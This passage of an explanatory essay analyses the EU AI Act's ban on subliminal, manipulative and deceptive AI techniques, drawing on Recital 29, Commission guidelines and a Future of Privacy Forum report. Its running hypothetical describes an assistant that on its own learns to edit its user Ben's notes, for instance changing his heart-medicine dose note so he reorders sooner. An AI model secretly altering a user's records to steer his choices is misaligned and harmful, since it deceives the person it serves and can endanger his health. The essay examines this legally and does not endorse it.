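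The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the guidelines are not binding, and their example of a subliminal technique is a video containing images or text that are technically visible but flash by too quickly for a viewer to consciously notice. Such a technique need not give the viewer a false belief, so it could be prohibited without being deceptive.

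The Act also departs from the view of some philosophers that deception requires intent. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that legislators extended the original proposal to cover systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended them to. That makes the rule easier to apply to Ben's assistant, which learned to edit notes without instructions from its developers. However, the word "purposefully" suggests that the technique itself must have a purpose. The grammar also leaves it unclear whether the word applies to deceptive techniques or only to manipulative ones.

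Under this rule, the amount of harm will often matter more than how we classify the technique. Losing a year's subscription fee may not be significant harm. If the assistant instead changed Ben's note about how much heart medicine to take, so that he would run out and reorder sooner, the harm could be severe. A regulator could then act without deciding whether the edit was manipulation or deception.

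The same is true of the implant. Even if changing Ben's brain directly isn't deception, he would not be conscious of the technique, and it would impair his ability to make an informed decision. Recital 29's examples of subliminal techniques are sounds, images and videos that people can't perceive, so a court might hesitate to call an electrical pulse in the brain subliminal. The court could still call the change manipulative, because the recital describes manipulative techniques as ones that subvert or impair a person's "autonomy, decision-making or free choice".

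The end of Recital 29 protects medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. This should cover a doctor who uses AI to adjust a patient's brain stimulator. The recital also does not count common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, as harmful manipulation in themselves. A company that used AI to choose the most calming blue for its tranquillizers would probably be safe under this provision, whether or not it had deceived its customers.
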